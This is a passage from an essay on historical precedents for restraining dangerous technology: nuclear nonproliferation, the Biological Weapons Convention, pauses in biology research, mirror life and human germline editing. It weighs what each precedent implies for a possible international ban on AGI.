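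Security guarantees have perhaps the clearest support. Gartzke and Kroenig report that these guarantees reduce a country's incentive to build its own weapons, and South Korea fits this finding well. Monteiro and Debs (2014), in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, explain which countries got the bomb by how threatened they were, how strong they were compared with their enemies, and how much protection an ally gave them. A weak state under threat may want the bomb badly but be unable to build it before an enemy attacks.

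All of these studies draw on the same short list of countries. Hundreds of country-years make a smaller effective sample than the count suggests, because the years of one country's programme are not independent. I put more weight on the finding that protection reduces demand, which the individual histories also support, than on any estimate of how well threats work.

### North Korea and Iran

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. In 1992 inspectors found discrepancies in its account of its plutonium. The next year it announced its withdrawal from the treaty, then suspended it one day before it took effect. In a 1994 deal with the United States, North Korea froze its plutonium production. The deal collapsed in 2002 after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. In January 2003 it announced its withdrawal again, arguing that it owed only one more day's notice, and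 in 2006 it tested a bomb. Although inspectors had caught North Korea early, the other members failed to stop one of the world's poorest countries in the more than a decade they had to respond.

Iran has stayed in the treaty, though inspectors can no longer see most of its programme. It accepted strict limits in a 2015 agreement that the United States abandoned in 2018, and then enriched uranium well beyond those limits. In June 2025 the IAEA's board found it in breach of its safeguards obligations, and Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. In July Iran's president signed a law suspending inspectors' access, according to DW's *Will Iran withdraw from nuclear non-proliferation treaty?* (2026). The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026 and killed the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei.

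In its last verified accounts, the IAEA recorded that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. Reaching that level takes well over nine-tenths of the work of enriching natural uranium to weapons grade. IAEA director Rafael Grossi has said the stockpile could be enough for as many as ten bombs. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that inspectors, who should check such material every month, have been unable to verify it since June 2025. In that time they have visited only the Bushehr power plant, most recently in September. They also do not know exactly where a new enrichment plant at Isfahan is, or whether it contains nuclear material, because the bombing began on the day they were due to see it.

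The attacks destroyed much of the programme, but they also left the outside world unable to monitor its most dangerous part. Governments that bombed a forbidden AI project might face the same problem if some of its chips, its researchers or a copy of its system survived.

The formal response has been slow. The IAEA's board must report a breach to the UN Security Council, but it twice delayed doing so in 2025 to give Iran time, according to a UK government statement, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). It reported Iran on 9 September 2026, for the first time in 20 years, according to Murphy's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The vote was 23 to 3, according to the Washington Examiner's *IAEA reports Iran nuclear program to UN Security Council*. Russia and China, which can each veto Council action, voted against.

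Iranian lawmakers have talked all autumn about leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 23 November the head of parliament's national security committee said parliament was ready to pass an exit law quickly if the leadership decided to leave, according to the Russian newspaper *Parlamentskaya Gazeta* (2026). Analysts who spoke to DW doubt that Iran will leave. Staying in and limiting inspections leaves others unsure what Iran will do, whereas three months' notice of withdrawal would give its enemies a reason to attack and time to prepare. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) suggests that the American midterm elections have made a new full-scale attack less likely for now.

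### A third failed conference

About every five years, the treaty's members meet to review it and try to agree on a closing document. They failed in 2015, when the United States objected to a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022, when Russia objected to references to the Ukrainian nuclear plant it was occupying. They failed again on 22 May 2026, and the conference's president, Do Hung Viet, called this third failure "disastrous for this regime". According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the text no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities.

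Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, is more inclined to blame the format, since a single regional dispute has caused each of the three conferences to fail. But six months later Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still found the members divided over disarmament, nonproliferation and peaceful uses.

These failures don't release any country from the treaty, and no new country has acquired nuclear weapons since North Korea's test 20 years ago. That record matters more than whether diplomats can agree on an eight-page text. Still, the countries that gave up the bomb see that the five recognized nuclear powers have kept theirs more than half a century after promising to negotiate disarmament. If Iran leaves the treaty, or if allies of the United States stop trusting its protection, some of the countries that gave up the bomb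 could reconsider, because they have the skills to build one. Levite warned that states practicing restraint might one day abandon it.

### The plan to have no national arsenals

The NPT allows some countries to have the bomb and not others. A ban on AGI would have to stop everybody, so a closer precedent is the 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control.

A committee under two American officials, Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, reported that work on peaceful atomic energy and work on bombs were, for much of the way, "interchangeable and interdependent". According to *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* (2019), an online history, the committee did not think inspections could deal with this overlap if each country ran its own nuclear industry. It wanted an international body to control fissile material and license nuclear activity, and the United States to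 give up its weapons once that body was working. Inspectors would then not have to judge what a national uranium plant was for, because any such plant outside the international system would be a violation.

The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946. He had added automatic punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs before they discussed controls. It was also building its own bomb, with the help of spies in the American project. Baruch's plan would have required it to stop and open its territory to inspection while the United States still had a monopoly. When the UN's atomic energy commission voted in December, the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

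Historians still argue about whether Baruch's terms were meant to succeed, but even a sincere version would have had to settle who gave up an advantage first. Leaders negotiating over AGI would have an easier task if they reached agreement before anyone had built it, but a harder one if a country believed it was a few months from finishing.

### What would correspond for AGI

The United States built and used the bomb before anyone tried to restrict it. After Hiroshima, no government needed a theoretical argument to see that the spread of nuclear weapons was dangerous. Physicists also knew how much uranium a bomb required, so inspectors could calculate how much missing material should concern them. A ban on AGI would have to come before anyone built it, because by the time the evidence was as clear as Hiroshima, nobody might be able to respond. Governments would have to act on arguments and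 on accidents with weaker systems, and regulators would have to guess how much compute was too much.

Acting early has some advantage. Maas found that states give up a technology more easily while its benefits are distant and uncertain. The bomb's military value was already beyond doubt in 1946, while the value of AGI is still partly a guess. But Sweden could postpone its decision on the bomb for a decade without any company losing money, whereas AI companies sell each step toward AGI as soon as they reach it.

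A second difference is that the states with the most power to enforce nuclear restraint did not have to give up their own weapons. Levite gives the United States most of the credit for discouraging other countries from building the bomb, which it did while keeping thousands of its own. A ban on AGI would require the United States and China to give up what they were stopping others from building. The nearest equivalent of the NPT would be an arrangement in which one or two governments built AGI and prevented everyone else from doing so. Dath ilan's secret project resembles this, with a single world government in charge. Such an arrangement would control who builds AGI, and it would be safe only if the builders could align it.

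Suppressing AGI would also have to meet a stricter standard of success. Nonproliferation counts as a success even with nine nuclear states, because nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945 and the nuclear states deter one another. If Yudkowsky is right about misaligned superintelligence, the first one would be enough to kill everyone. A system that let ten of 17 serious attempts succeed would then have failed, however many other countries it discouraged from trying.

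Finally, South Korea could go without the bomb because American troops and nuclear weapons protected it. Under a universal ban on AGI, no country could rely on an ally's AGI for protection. Instead, countries would need confidence that nobody else was building AGI and a promise from the strongest powers to stop anyone who tried. Governments could also offer a share in the benefits of existing AI, much as the NPT offers civilian nuclear technology, though India's case shows that such help can bring a country closer to what it has renounced. Ukraine's experience would make many governments doubt the promise. They would want to verify for themselves that their rivals had stopped, as Argentina and Brazil do, and to detect any violation early enough to respond.

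## Biological weapons and dangerous biology research

The Biological Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapons, but it has never had inspectors to check members' laboratories. It opened for signature in April 1972 and now has 189 members. The Soviet Union helped negotiate it, signed it on the first day, and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

### Why the United States gave up germ weapons

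American scientists began developing biological weapons during the Second World War. By the late 1960s they had a production plant in Arkansas, and their trials over the Pacific suggested that an aircraft could spread germs across a very large area. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon nevertheless announced that the United States would destroy its stocks and keep only defensive research. Three months later he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce.

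Nixon gave up little that his generals wanted. Germs act slowly and depend on the weather, and a contagious one could infect the side that released it. Nixon also had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack. His speechwriter William Safire recalled him saying that he would never use germs, and that he would respond with nuclear weapons if anybody used them on the United States. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who advised the government, was more concerned that biological weapons might one day let a poor state kill as many people as a nuclear bomb could. The United States, as the richest country, therefore had no interest in showing others how to make them.

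The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of germ weapons in war but let countries make and store them. Members of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins in types or quantities that they cannot justify for peaceful or protective purposes. They also give up equipment for delivering them as weapons.

The Biological Weapons Convention does not mention research. A laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine, so whether it is breaking the convention depends on why it grows the anthrax and how much. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

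### Biopreparat

In the early 1970s the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov persuaded Soviet leaders that genetic engineering could produce better weapons. In 1973, the year after they signed the Biological Weapons Convention, they set up Biopreparat, which was publicly a civilian maker of medicines and vaccines. Ken Alibek, its former deputy director, later estimated that it employed more than 30,000 people and that the whole weapons programme employed about 60,000. The programme's staff worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and Marburg virus at dozens of sites. Engineers designed one plant, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, to make about 300 tons of anthrax in a 220-day wartime run.

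Even a programme of this size stayed largely hidden. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected a breach of the convention. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists, including Meselson, found this explanation plausible. He could not investigate on site until 1992. His team then worked out where the victims had been on a single day and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

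By then a defector had confirmed that the Soviet programme existed. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected during a trip to Paris in October 1989 and told British intelligence that the programme was about ten times larger than they had thought. Britain and the United States pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private, and in January 1991 their experts visited four sites, where their hosts denied that the programme existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992, 20 years after the Soviet Union had signed the Biological Weapons Convention. Russia never opened its main military laboratories to foreign inspectors, and American officials have continued to accuse it of working on biological weapons.

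Alibek wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon and had assumed that the Americans had a secret programme too. As far as anyone knows, the United States didn't have one, but it had no way to prove that. Inspectors might have reassured the Soviet Union about the United States as well as exposing Biopreparat, but Soviet leaders probably wouldn't have let them in.

In the 1990s the convention's members negotiated a system of inspections. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would fail to catch cheats and would learn the secrets of American drug companies and defense laboratories. AI companies would have similar secrets to protect.

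### Whether anybody wanted the weapons

Biopreparat is the best evidence that a ban without inspection can fail completely against a powerful state. But most other members of the treaty seem to have complied, and no government today admits to having biological weapons. A common explanation is that most of them had little military use for such weapons and would have avoided them even without a treaty.

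Nixon's reasons support this explanation, and so does the short list of known cheats. South Africa's apartheid government ran a secret biological weapons programme in the 1980s, as Think Global Health notes. Iraq, which had signed the convention but not ratified it, filled bombs with anthrax and botulinum toxin before the 1991 Gulf War. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to spread the same two agents in the early 1990s but harmed nobody with them, so it turned to nerve gas.

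However, Soviet leaders thought germ weapons useful enough to put 60,000 people to work on them, despite the convention. The convention worked best on the governments that wanted the weapons least. Restraining those governments still matters, because a world with a few secret programmes is safer than one with many open ones. But the countries most able to build AGI are also among the keenest to have it, and none of them has a substitute for it as good as the nuclear weapons Nixon still had when he gave up biological ones.

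### The recombinant DNA pause

American biologists worried about the same techniques that attracted Soviet weapons designers. By 1973 biologists could cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another, producing what is called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, had planned to put genes from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumors in rodents, and Berg postponed the experiment after colleagues asked what would happen if the bacterium escaped.

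In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking biologists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or new abilities to make toxins, and the other would join bacterial DNA to DNA from animal viruses. The signers had no legal authority, but as far as anyone could tell, scientists in the West complied, while Soviet scientists continued their experiments with recombinant DNA.

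The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 more than a hundred scientists, along with lawyers and journalists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California to decide whether to lift it. They agreed to resume most experiments under precautions that increased with the risk, but kept some of the most dangerous ones off limits. Many of the permitted experiments would use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the recommendations into guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

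The scientists also had a selfish motive. Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* describes their fear that Congress would write stricter rules if they could not agree on their own. One participant thought the guidelines were "probably the fastest route towards the science we know". This motive probably makes the episode more useful as a precedent, since it suggests that researchers will accept a pause if they expect something worse without one. It also helps explain why the pause was so short, since most of the people at Asilomar wanted to get back to work. By 1978, scientists had used bacteria to make human insulin.

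### Gain-of-function research

In gain-of-function research, scientists alter a germ so that it spreads more easily, causes worse disease or infects new hosts. They hope to learn which natural strains might start a pandemic and to prepare vaccines. In 2011 teams in the Netherlands and Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass through the air between ferrets. After an outcry, leading flu researchers agreed in January 2012 to pause such work for 60 days. The pause lasted a year while governments reviewed the safety rules.

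The American government imposed the next pause itself. In the summer of 2014 federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu, and somebody found forgotten vials of smallpox in an NIH storeroom. That October the White House stopped new funding for experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous, and asked researchers with other funding to stop too. The pause initially affected 21 projects, but over the next three years NIH let about half of them continue. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government adopted a system for reviewing risky proposals one by one.

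Officials lifted the pause because they had a procedure for deciding which experiments to fund. Nobody had shown by then that the research was safe, and scientists still disagreed about whether it was worth doing.

An executive order in 2025 suspended funding for research that might be dangerous. On 20 July 2026, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced the 2017 system. It prohibits federal funding for experiments that could seriously harm society, for example by making a germ more transmissible, helping it evade vaccines or recreating an extinct one. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life sciences money for up to five years. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) describes the policy as the first explicit prohibition of such work.

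The ban has no end date, but it is a presidential policy, so a later president could withdraw it. Officials must also review it at least every four years. It restricts only federal funding, and according to the policy, stopping all such research in the United States would take a new law.

Researchers also disagree about what the new US policy on high-risk pathogen research covers. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) quotes the Stanford epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, as saying that the policy could be too loose or too strict. Forty projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold, and about half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports similar objections from the American Society for Microbiology, which fears that the ban will make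 it harder to respond to outbreaks. A rule against dangerous AI research would raise the same difficulty, because much of the work of finding a hazard resembles the work of creating one.

### Mirror life

Biologists have gone furthest in opposing mirror bacteria, which nobody has built. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life uses the same form of each, with right-handed DNA and left-handed proteins. A mirror bacterium would use the reverse form of each.

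Such a bacterium might function normally, but other organisms would have trouble recognizing it. The immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to stop it, and so might the viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check. It might still be able to feed itself, since some bacteria live on simple nutrients that have no handedness, such as carbon dioxide. If it escaped, it could cause incurable infections and destroy ecosystems, and nobody could reliably get rid of it.

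Scientists raised this danger in *Science* in 1992, but this did not deter funders. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) recounts that as late as 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a group that wanted to build mirror cells. Chinese and European agencies paid for related work. Attitudes changed in December 2024, when 38 scientists published a second warning in *Science*, supported by a long technical report. The scientists included Nobel laureates and people who had been trying to build mirror life. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had abandoned her work toward a mirror cell after studying the risks, according to The Express Tribune's *'Mirror bacteria' synthesis could pose threat to humanity, experts warn*.

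Other institutions soon took up the warning. Germany's biological safety committee examined the technical report and supported its main findings. Participants at a meeting for Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly showed it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium. Several American funders said they would not pay for attempts to create mirror life, and the July 2026 policy bars federal agencies from funding the creation of mirror organisms.

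As of late 2026, however, most of this restraint is voluntary. Huxiu reported in September that no government had outlawed the research and that scientists were divided over whether any should. There is no global moratorium either. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026), published in November, still explains the basics to officials who may never have heard of the subject. It estimates that scientists might be able to create mirror life in 10 to 30 years. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026), also published in November, describes a possible way to detect it.

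The parts needed to build a mirror-image organism are becoming available. *Mirror Life*, a brief by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, says that laboratories have already made enzymes that copy mirror-image genetic material. The board wants governments to agree on red lines well before anyone can assemble a whole organism.

Choosing those lines is the hardest part. Individual mirror molecules are fairly harmless and could make good medicines, because the body is slow to break them down. The main dispute is over the mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the structure that builds a cell's proteins. It would make mirror drugs easier to manufacture, but it is also among the most difficult parts of a mirror cell to make. In BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, Sebastian Oehm, whose company works on mirror proteins, argues that the line should fall some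 way short of a whole organism, so that a small violation does not immediately put the world at risk. Others see no reason to give up a useful tool that is far from being alive. Another proposal is to let companies sell short pieces of mirror DNA but nothing close to a whole genome, which would give governments a choke point.

Some experts doubt the danger itself. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, notes that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune reactions in some animal studies. He also expects several common antibiotics to work on mirror bacteria, though computer simulations by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, suggest that few would. The centre is offering grants for experiments that could help settle both questions without bringing anyone closer to a mirror cell. Researchers may have no similarly safe way to find out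 how a superintelligence would behave.

### How close mirror life is to AGI

Mirror life is the best example of scientists trying to stop something before it exists, which a halt to AGI would also require. A general warning in 1992 achieved little, but a later, detailed warning from scientists who had wanted to create mirror life changed the field's direction within about a year, without a disaster to persuade them. This is encouraging because good arguments about AI could do the same. However, many of the people who warn that AI could cause extinction are still building the systems they warn about.

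Mirror life is also much easier to give up. As Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman write in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (2025), nobody is known to be trying to build mirror bacteria, and their clearest use would be to make molecules that chemists can already make in other ways. A determined effort to build them might cost $500 million to $1 billion and still take years. Mirror bacteria would also make a poor weapon, because they would probably harm the country that released them.

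Biologists can therefore get nearly everything they want from mirror chemistry without making mirror organisms. AI developers can't separate useful work from dangerous work as easily. They could build only narrow systems, such as those that predict protein shapes, but customers pay most for general ones, and every improvement in a general system may bring AGI closer.

Biologists also have not yet had to resist much temptation. Mirror life would not count as a resisted temptation by AI Impacts' standard, since nobody can build it yet, and the campaign against it is only two years old. Biologists' restraint will be seriously tested when a laboratory has both a mirror ribosome and a working synthetic cell and could combine them in a few months.

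### Pauses that ended and bans that did not

The cases differ in how many people had to cooperate and in how much they lost by it.

| Case | Who had to agree | Who could do the work | What they gave up | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | Governments | Dozens of states with a vaccine or drug industry | A weapon few armies relied on | Still in force, despite 20 years of Soviet cheating |
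| Recombinant DNA pause, 1974–75 | Biologists in one new field | A small but growing number of laboratories | Some experiments, for seven months | Most work resumed under safety rules |
| Gain-of-function funding pause, 2014–17 | One government | A few specialized laboratories; the pause first hit 21 projects | Federal grants, for three years | Work resumed under case-by-case review |
| Mirror life, since 2024 | Scientists and funders | Nobody yet | A possible way to make mirror-image drugs | Nobody is known to be trying |

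The recombinant DNA pause needed the most goodwill, because Berg had no power over anyone. But his field was small enough for its leaders to know one another, and most of them worked at universities and depended on the same few funders. The White House did not need goodwill in 2014, because it was paying for the research. Neither method would work as well on AI. The leading developers are competing companies funded by investors and customers, so a government cannot stop them by withholding grants. It would have to pass a law, which the July 2026 policy says would also be needed to stop private gain-of-function research.

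These cases are good evidence that scientists can pause. They stopped promising work quickly, sometimes without any law, and mostly held off for as long as they had promised. But all the completed pauses were short, and each ended once the people in charge agreed on a way to continue. An AGI pause that followed this pattern would probably end with a set of safety rules, whether or not anyone had solved alignment. That would be a good outcome if the rules were adequate, as they seem to have been for recombinant DNA. Biologists could also correct the rules as they went along, which AI developers could not do if the first serious mistake killed everyone.

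There is much less evidence about ending research for good. The United States has kept Nixon's promise for 57 years, as far as anyone knows, but he renounced only the weapons, and American defense laboratories continued to study anthrax. In 2001 somebody mailed anthrax spores to journalists and senators, killing five people, and the FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at one of those laboratories. A ban on AGI modeled on the Biological Weapons Convention would forbid companies to build the system but let researchers learn how, and it would become harder to enforce as they learned more.

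Mirror life could become the first line of research that scientists permanently give up because of its expected consequences. But they cannot make it yet, so heritable gene editing, which laboratories can already do, is a harder test of their resolve.

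## Editing the human germline

The human germline consists of eggs, sperm, the cells that produce them, and early embryos. A change to its DNA can pass to every later generation, whereas a change to a patient's blood cells is not inherited. Doctors are already allowed to edit patients' cells. In December 2023 American regulators approved the first treatment based on CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen point, for people with sickle cell disease. Some laboratories also edit human embryos and then destroy them. Heritable editing means placing an edited embryo in a womb to produce a child. Hardly anyone is known to have done this, although it requires little more than a fertility clinic and widely sold laboratory materials.

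### The rules against edited babies

*Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues, 2020) surveyed the policies of 106 countries. It found that 75 prohibit starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo and none explicitly permits it. Five of the 75 allow for possible exceptions, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Assessing the Global Policy Landscape for Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*. Only 23 countries prohibit laboratory work, 11 permit it, and most have no specific policy on it. The survey counted guidelines as well as laws, so some of the 75 prohibitions carried no criminal penalty.

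No global treaty covers human germline editing. According to *Technology-responsive regulation for genome editing*, international governance consists mainly of summit statements and expert reports, which cannot be enforced unless countries adopt them. The Oviedo Convention, a treaty on biomedicine, binds 29 European countries.

The United States restricts heritable editing through annual spending bills. Since 1996 Congress has barred federal funding for research that creates or destroys human embryos. A separate clause stops the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from accepting applications for trials that involve heritably modified embryos, and such trials are illegal without the FDA's permission. Congress has renewed this clause every year since 2015, but the ban would lapse if legislators left it out. *Riders on the Storm Part 1* (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026) describes the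 latest version, in a 2027 spending bill that the House of Representatives passed in June 2026.

Scientists have their own norms on germline editing. In 2015 Huang Junjiu's team at Sun Yat-sen University in China became the first to edit human embryos, using ones that could not have developed into babies. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025) reports that *Nature* and *Science* both rejected the team's paper. Most Western scientists disapproved of the work. Later that year the organizers of an international summit endorsed laboratory research on embryos but opposed any pregnancy with edited embryos until researchers had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed. This is a pause with stated conditions, and scientists have gradually come to describe it that way. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research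 moved heritable editing from its "prohibited" category to "currently not permitted".

### He Jiankui's experiment

He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, recruited couples in which the man had HIV. He used CRISPR to disable CCR5 in their embryos. This gene encodes a protein that most strains of HIV use to enter cells. The edit offered the children little benefit, because fertility clinics could already prevent a father from passing on the virus by washing his sperm. One woman gave birth to twin girls in 2018, and another later had a third edited child.

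He Jiankui had told several American scientists about his plans, and at least one of them knew of the pregnancy months before the birth, but none of them made the information public. On 25 November 2018 Antonio Regalado, a reporter at MIT Technology Review, revealed that He's team had listed the trial in a Chinese online registry. Within hours the Associated Press reported the birth of the twins, and He released videos about them. Three days later he defended the experiment at the second international summit, in Hong Kong.

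In December 2019, a Chinese court convicted He Jiankui of practicing medicine illegally, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000. Zou and colleagues explain that he had plainly broken a 2003 guideline against such experiments, but that it specified no criminal charge or sentence.

China then filled the gap by adding an article on human embryo research to its Civil Code in May 2020 and making it a crime that December to implant an edited embryo. In July 2024 a national ethics committee issued guidelines that call any clinical research on heritable editing "irresponsible and not allowed" at present, but set out conditions under which officials could consider it later. Zou and colleagues think the tone of the guidelines is more supportive of research than that of earlier Chinese policies.

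He Jiankui is free again and continues to work on gene editing without government support, according to *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025). In January 2026 he told the New York Times that all three gene-edited children were healthy, but nobody has independently examined them.

### One violator in eight years

The norm against editing the human germline did not stop He Jiankui. The registry entry did not alert the authorities in time, and the scientists he confided in kept quiet. Sandberg cites him as an example of the completion conjecture, the idea that if something can be done, somebody will eventually do it.

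But no other researcher is known to have produced an edited child in the eight years since. The Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov wanted to edit embryos to prevent inherited deafness, but he did not get official approval and did not go ahead. Many laboratories have the skills, so their restraint shows that the norm has worked well without inspectors to enforce it.

The true number of edited children could be higher. The world learned about He because he wanted recognition for his work and left a public record. A private clinic with wealthy clients would have good reason to avoid attention and public records, and an edited child looks like any other. But a large hidden practice seems unlikely, because many doctors, embryologists and parents would have to keep the secret.

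On balance the norm held. It could survive He Jiankui's violation because he put only three children and their possible descendants at risk, whereas a ban on AGI might not survive even one violation.

### Safer methods and new money

Early restraint was due in large part to how poorly the technique worked. In 2020 Dieter Egli's group at Columbia University used CRISPR on human embryos to remove a mutation that causes blindness. The repair failed in about half of them, and some lost an entire chromosome. In June 2026 the group described embryos altered by base editing, a newer method that swaps single letters of DNA without cutting through both strands. Zimmer (2026) reports that the group changed two genes, sometimes both in the same embryo, with none of the extensive damage seen before.

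The method is still far from safe. Most of the edited embryos were mosaics, with a change in some cells but not others. When the researchers delivered the editor as RNA instead of protein, the embryos stopped developing. Egli's team called clinical use premature. But in Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses*, Alexis Komor of the University of California, San Diego, says that a "gentleman's agreement" had limited embryo editing in American universities and that the Columbia team may have broken it. Any such agreement was already loose, since the same group had edited embryos six years earlier. Journals have also become more willing to publish embryo editing research. *Nature*, which rejected Huang's paper in 2015, published a study from the Columbia team in September 2026 on how edited embryos repair their DNA, according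 to IOCB Prague's *A study in Nature sheds new light on DNA repair* (2026).

Investors have also become interested. In August 2025 the entrepreneur Cathy Tie told NPR (2025) about her company Manhattan Project, later renamed Manhattan Genomics, which was the first to announce publicly that it would try to make gene-edited babies. It closed in March 2026 because of what Tie called "co-founder conflict", according to Undark (2026), and she started another company, Origin Genomics. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) describes its early tests in New York. A Californian competitor, Bootstrap Bio, had shut down in late 2025. Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and Sam Altman of OpenAI have funded a third venture, Preventive, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Silicon Valley's race to produce genetically engineered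 humans*. None of these companies has reported a pregnancy.

The American funding ban may have made this commercial interest more influential. Since the government will not pay for Egli's work, Nucleus Genomics will support the next stage. The company screens embryos for disease and sells predictions about their height and intelligence. It describes itself as "a natural pathway" for eventually bringing embryo editing into clinics.

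Established gene-therapy organizations want the opposite. In May 2025 three of them, including the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable editing. Their reasons, given in ISCT (2025), are that nobody has shown it is safe, few patients need it while other therapies are advancing quickly, and there is no global agreement on the ethics. They repeated the call that November in response to the new companies. *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) made the same case in August 2026. The organizations represent people who develop treatments for existing patients, and another scandal over edited babies could hurt that business, so caution also serves their own interests, as it did at Asilomar.

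### Whether restraint is weakening

National rules have mostly become stricter. On 17 July 2026 Japan's parliament banned implanting edited embryos, with penalties of up to ten years in prison, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Enacts Bill to Regulate Gene-Edited "Designer Babies"*. Basic research remains legal, but scientists must submit their plans to the government and wait up to 60 days before starting.

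South Africa, by contrast, briefly moved toward allowing heritable editing. In May 2024 its research ethics council adopted guidelines that allowed for eventual clinical trials, subject to a minister's approval and long-term monitoring of the children. The council had consulted few people outside research ethics committees. Critics objected that the guidelines provided for the birth of edited children, and in July 2025 the council repealed them. Thaldar, Soni and colleagues, who support the guidelines, say in *Heritable human genome editing and the politics of law* (2025) that an "indefinite placeholder" replaced them. South Africans were still debating in November 2026 whether to allow heritable editing at all.

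Restraint is therefore weakening among scientists and investors, while the law against pregnancies from edited embryos holds or tightens. Better techniques will put more pressure on the law, because safety is the easiest objection to explain and the most likely to disappear. The objection that few patients need heritable editing may last longer. Most couples at risk of passing on a serious genetic disease can have their embryos screened and choose a healthy one. Fyodor Urnov, a geneticist at the University of California, Berkeley, asks why anyone would replace a procedure backed by decades of experience with one whose risks nobody can fully remove. Treatments after birth are also improving. In 2025 doctors treated a baby with a potentially lethal disorder using base editing customized for that patient.

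Demand would be much greater if parents could use editing to have cleverer or healthier children. That is still distant, because hundreds or thousands of genes influence many traits and Egli thinks the limit for one embryo may be about three to five edits. The ban has not yet been tested by a procedure that is both reasonably safe and attractive to millions of people.

### Yudkowsky's objection

In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, an anonymous participant used the example of genetic engineering to defend the idea of slowing AI through public fear. Yudkowsky had suggested that a campaign against AI might gain as little as three months, and the participant guessed that a lack of public support had slowed research on modifying humans by more than that.

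Yudkowsky answered that the example showed how little control anyone has over public fear. He thought the public had been hostile from the start, had rejected good kinds of genetic modification along with the bad, and had driven the science into other countries. Nobody had planned this or guided it toward a useful end. He worried that fear of AI would be just as hard to steer.

Each part of his complaint has some support. Most of the prohibitions make no exception for severe disease, and South Africa's attempt to define acceptable uses lasted 14 months. The United States prohibits three-person IVF, in which doctors combine the parents' DNA with a donor's mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. Clinics in countries with little regulation now routinely sell the procedure to foreigners, according to an investigation summarized in the Center for Genetics and Society's *South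 Africa amended its research guidelines*.

But he overstates how indiscriminate the reaction was. Britain allows mitochondrial donation under license, even though the donor's mitochondria can pass to later generations. Scientists also separated editing patients from editing babies, and governments approved the first and forbade the second. Foreign countries did not remain havens for long either. China imprisoned He Jiankui and wrote a new criminal law.

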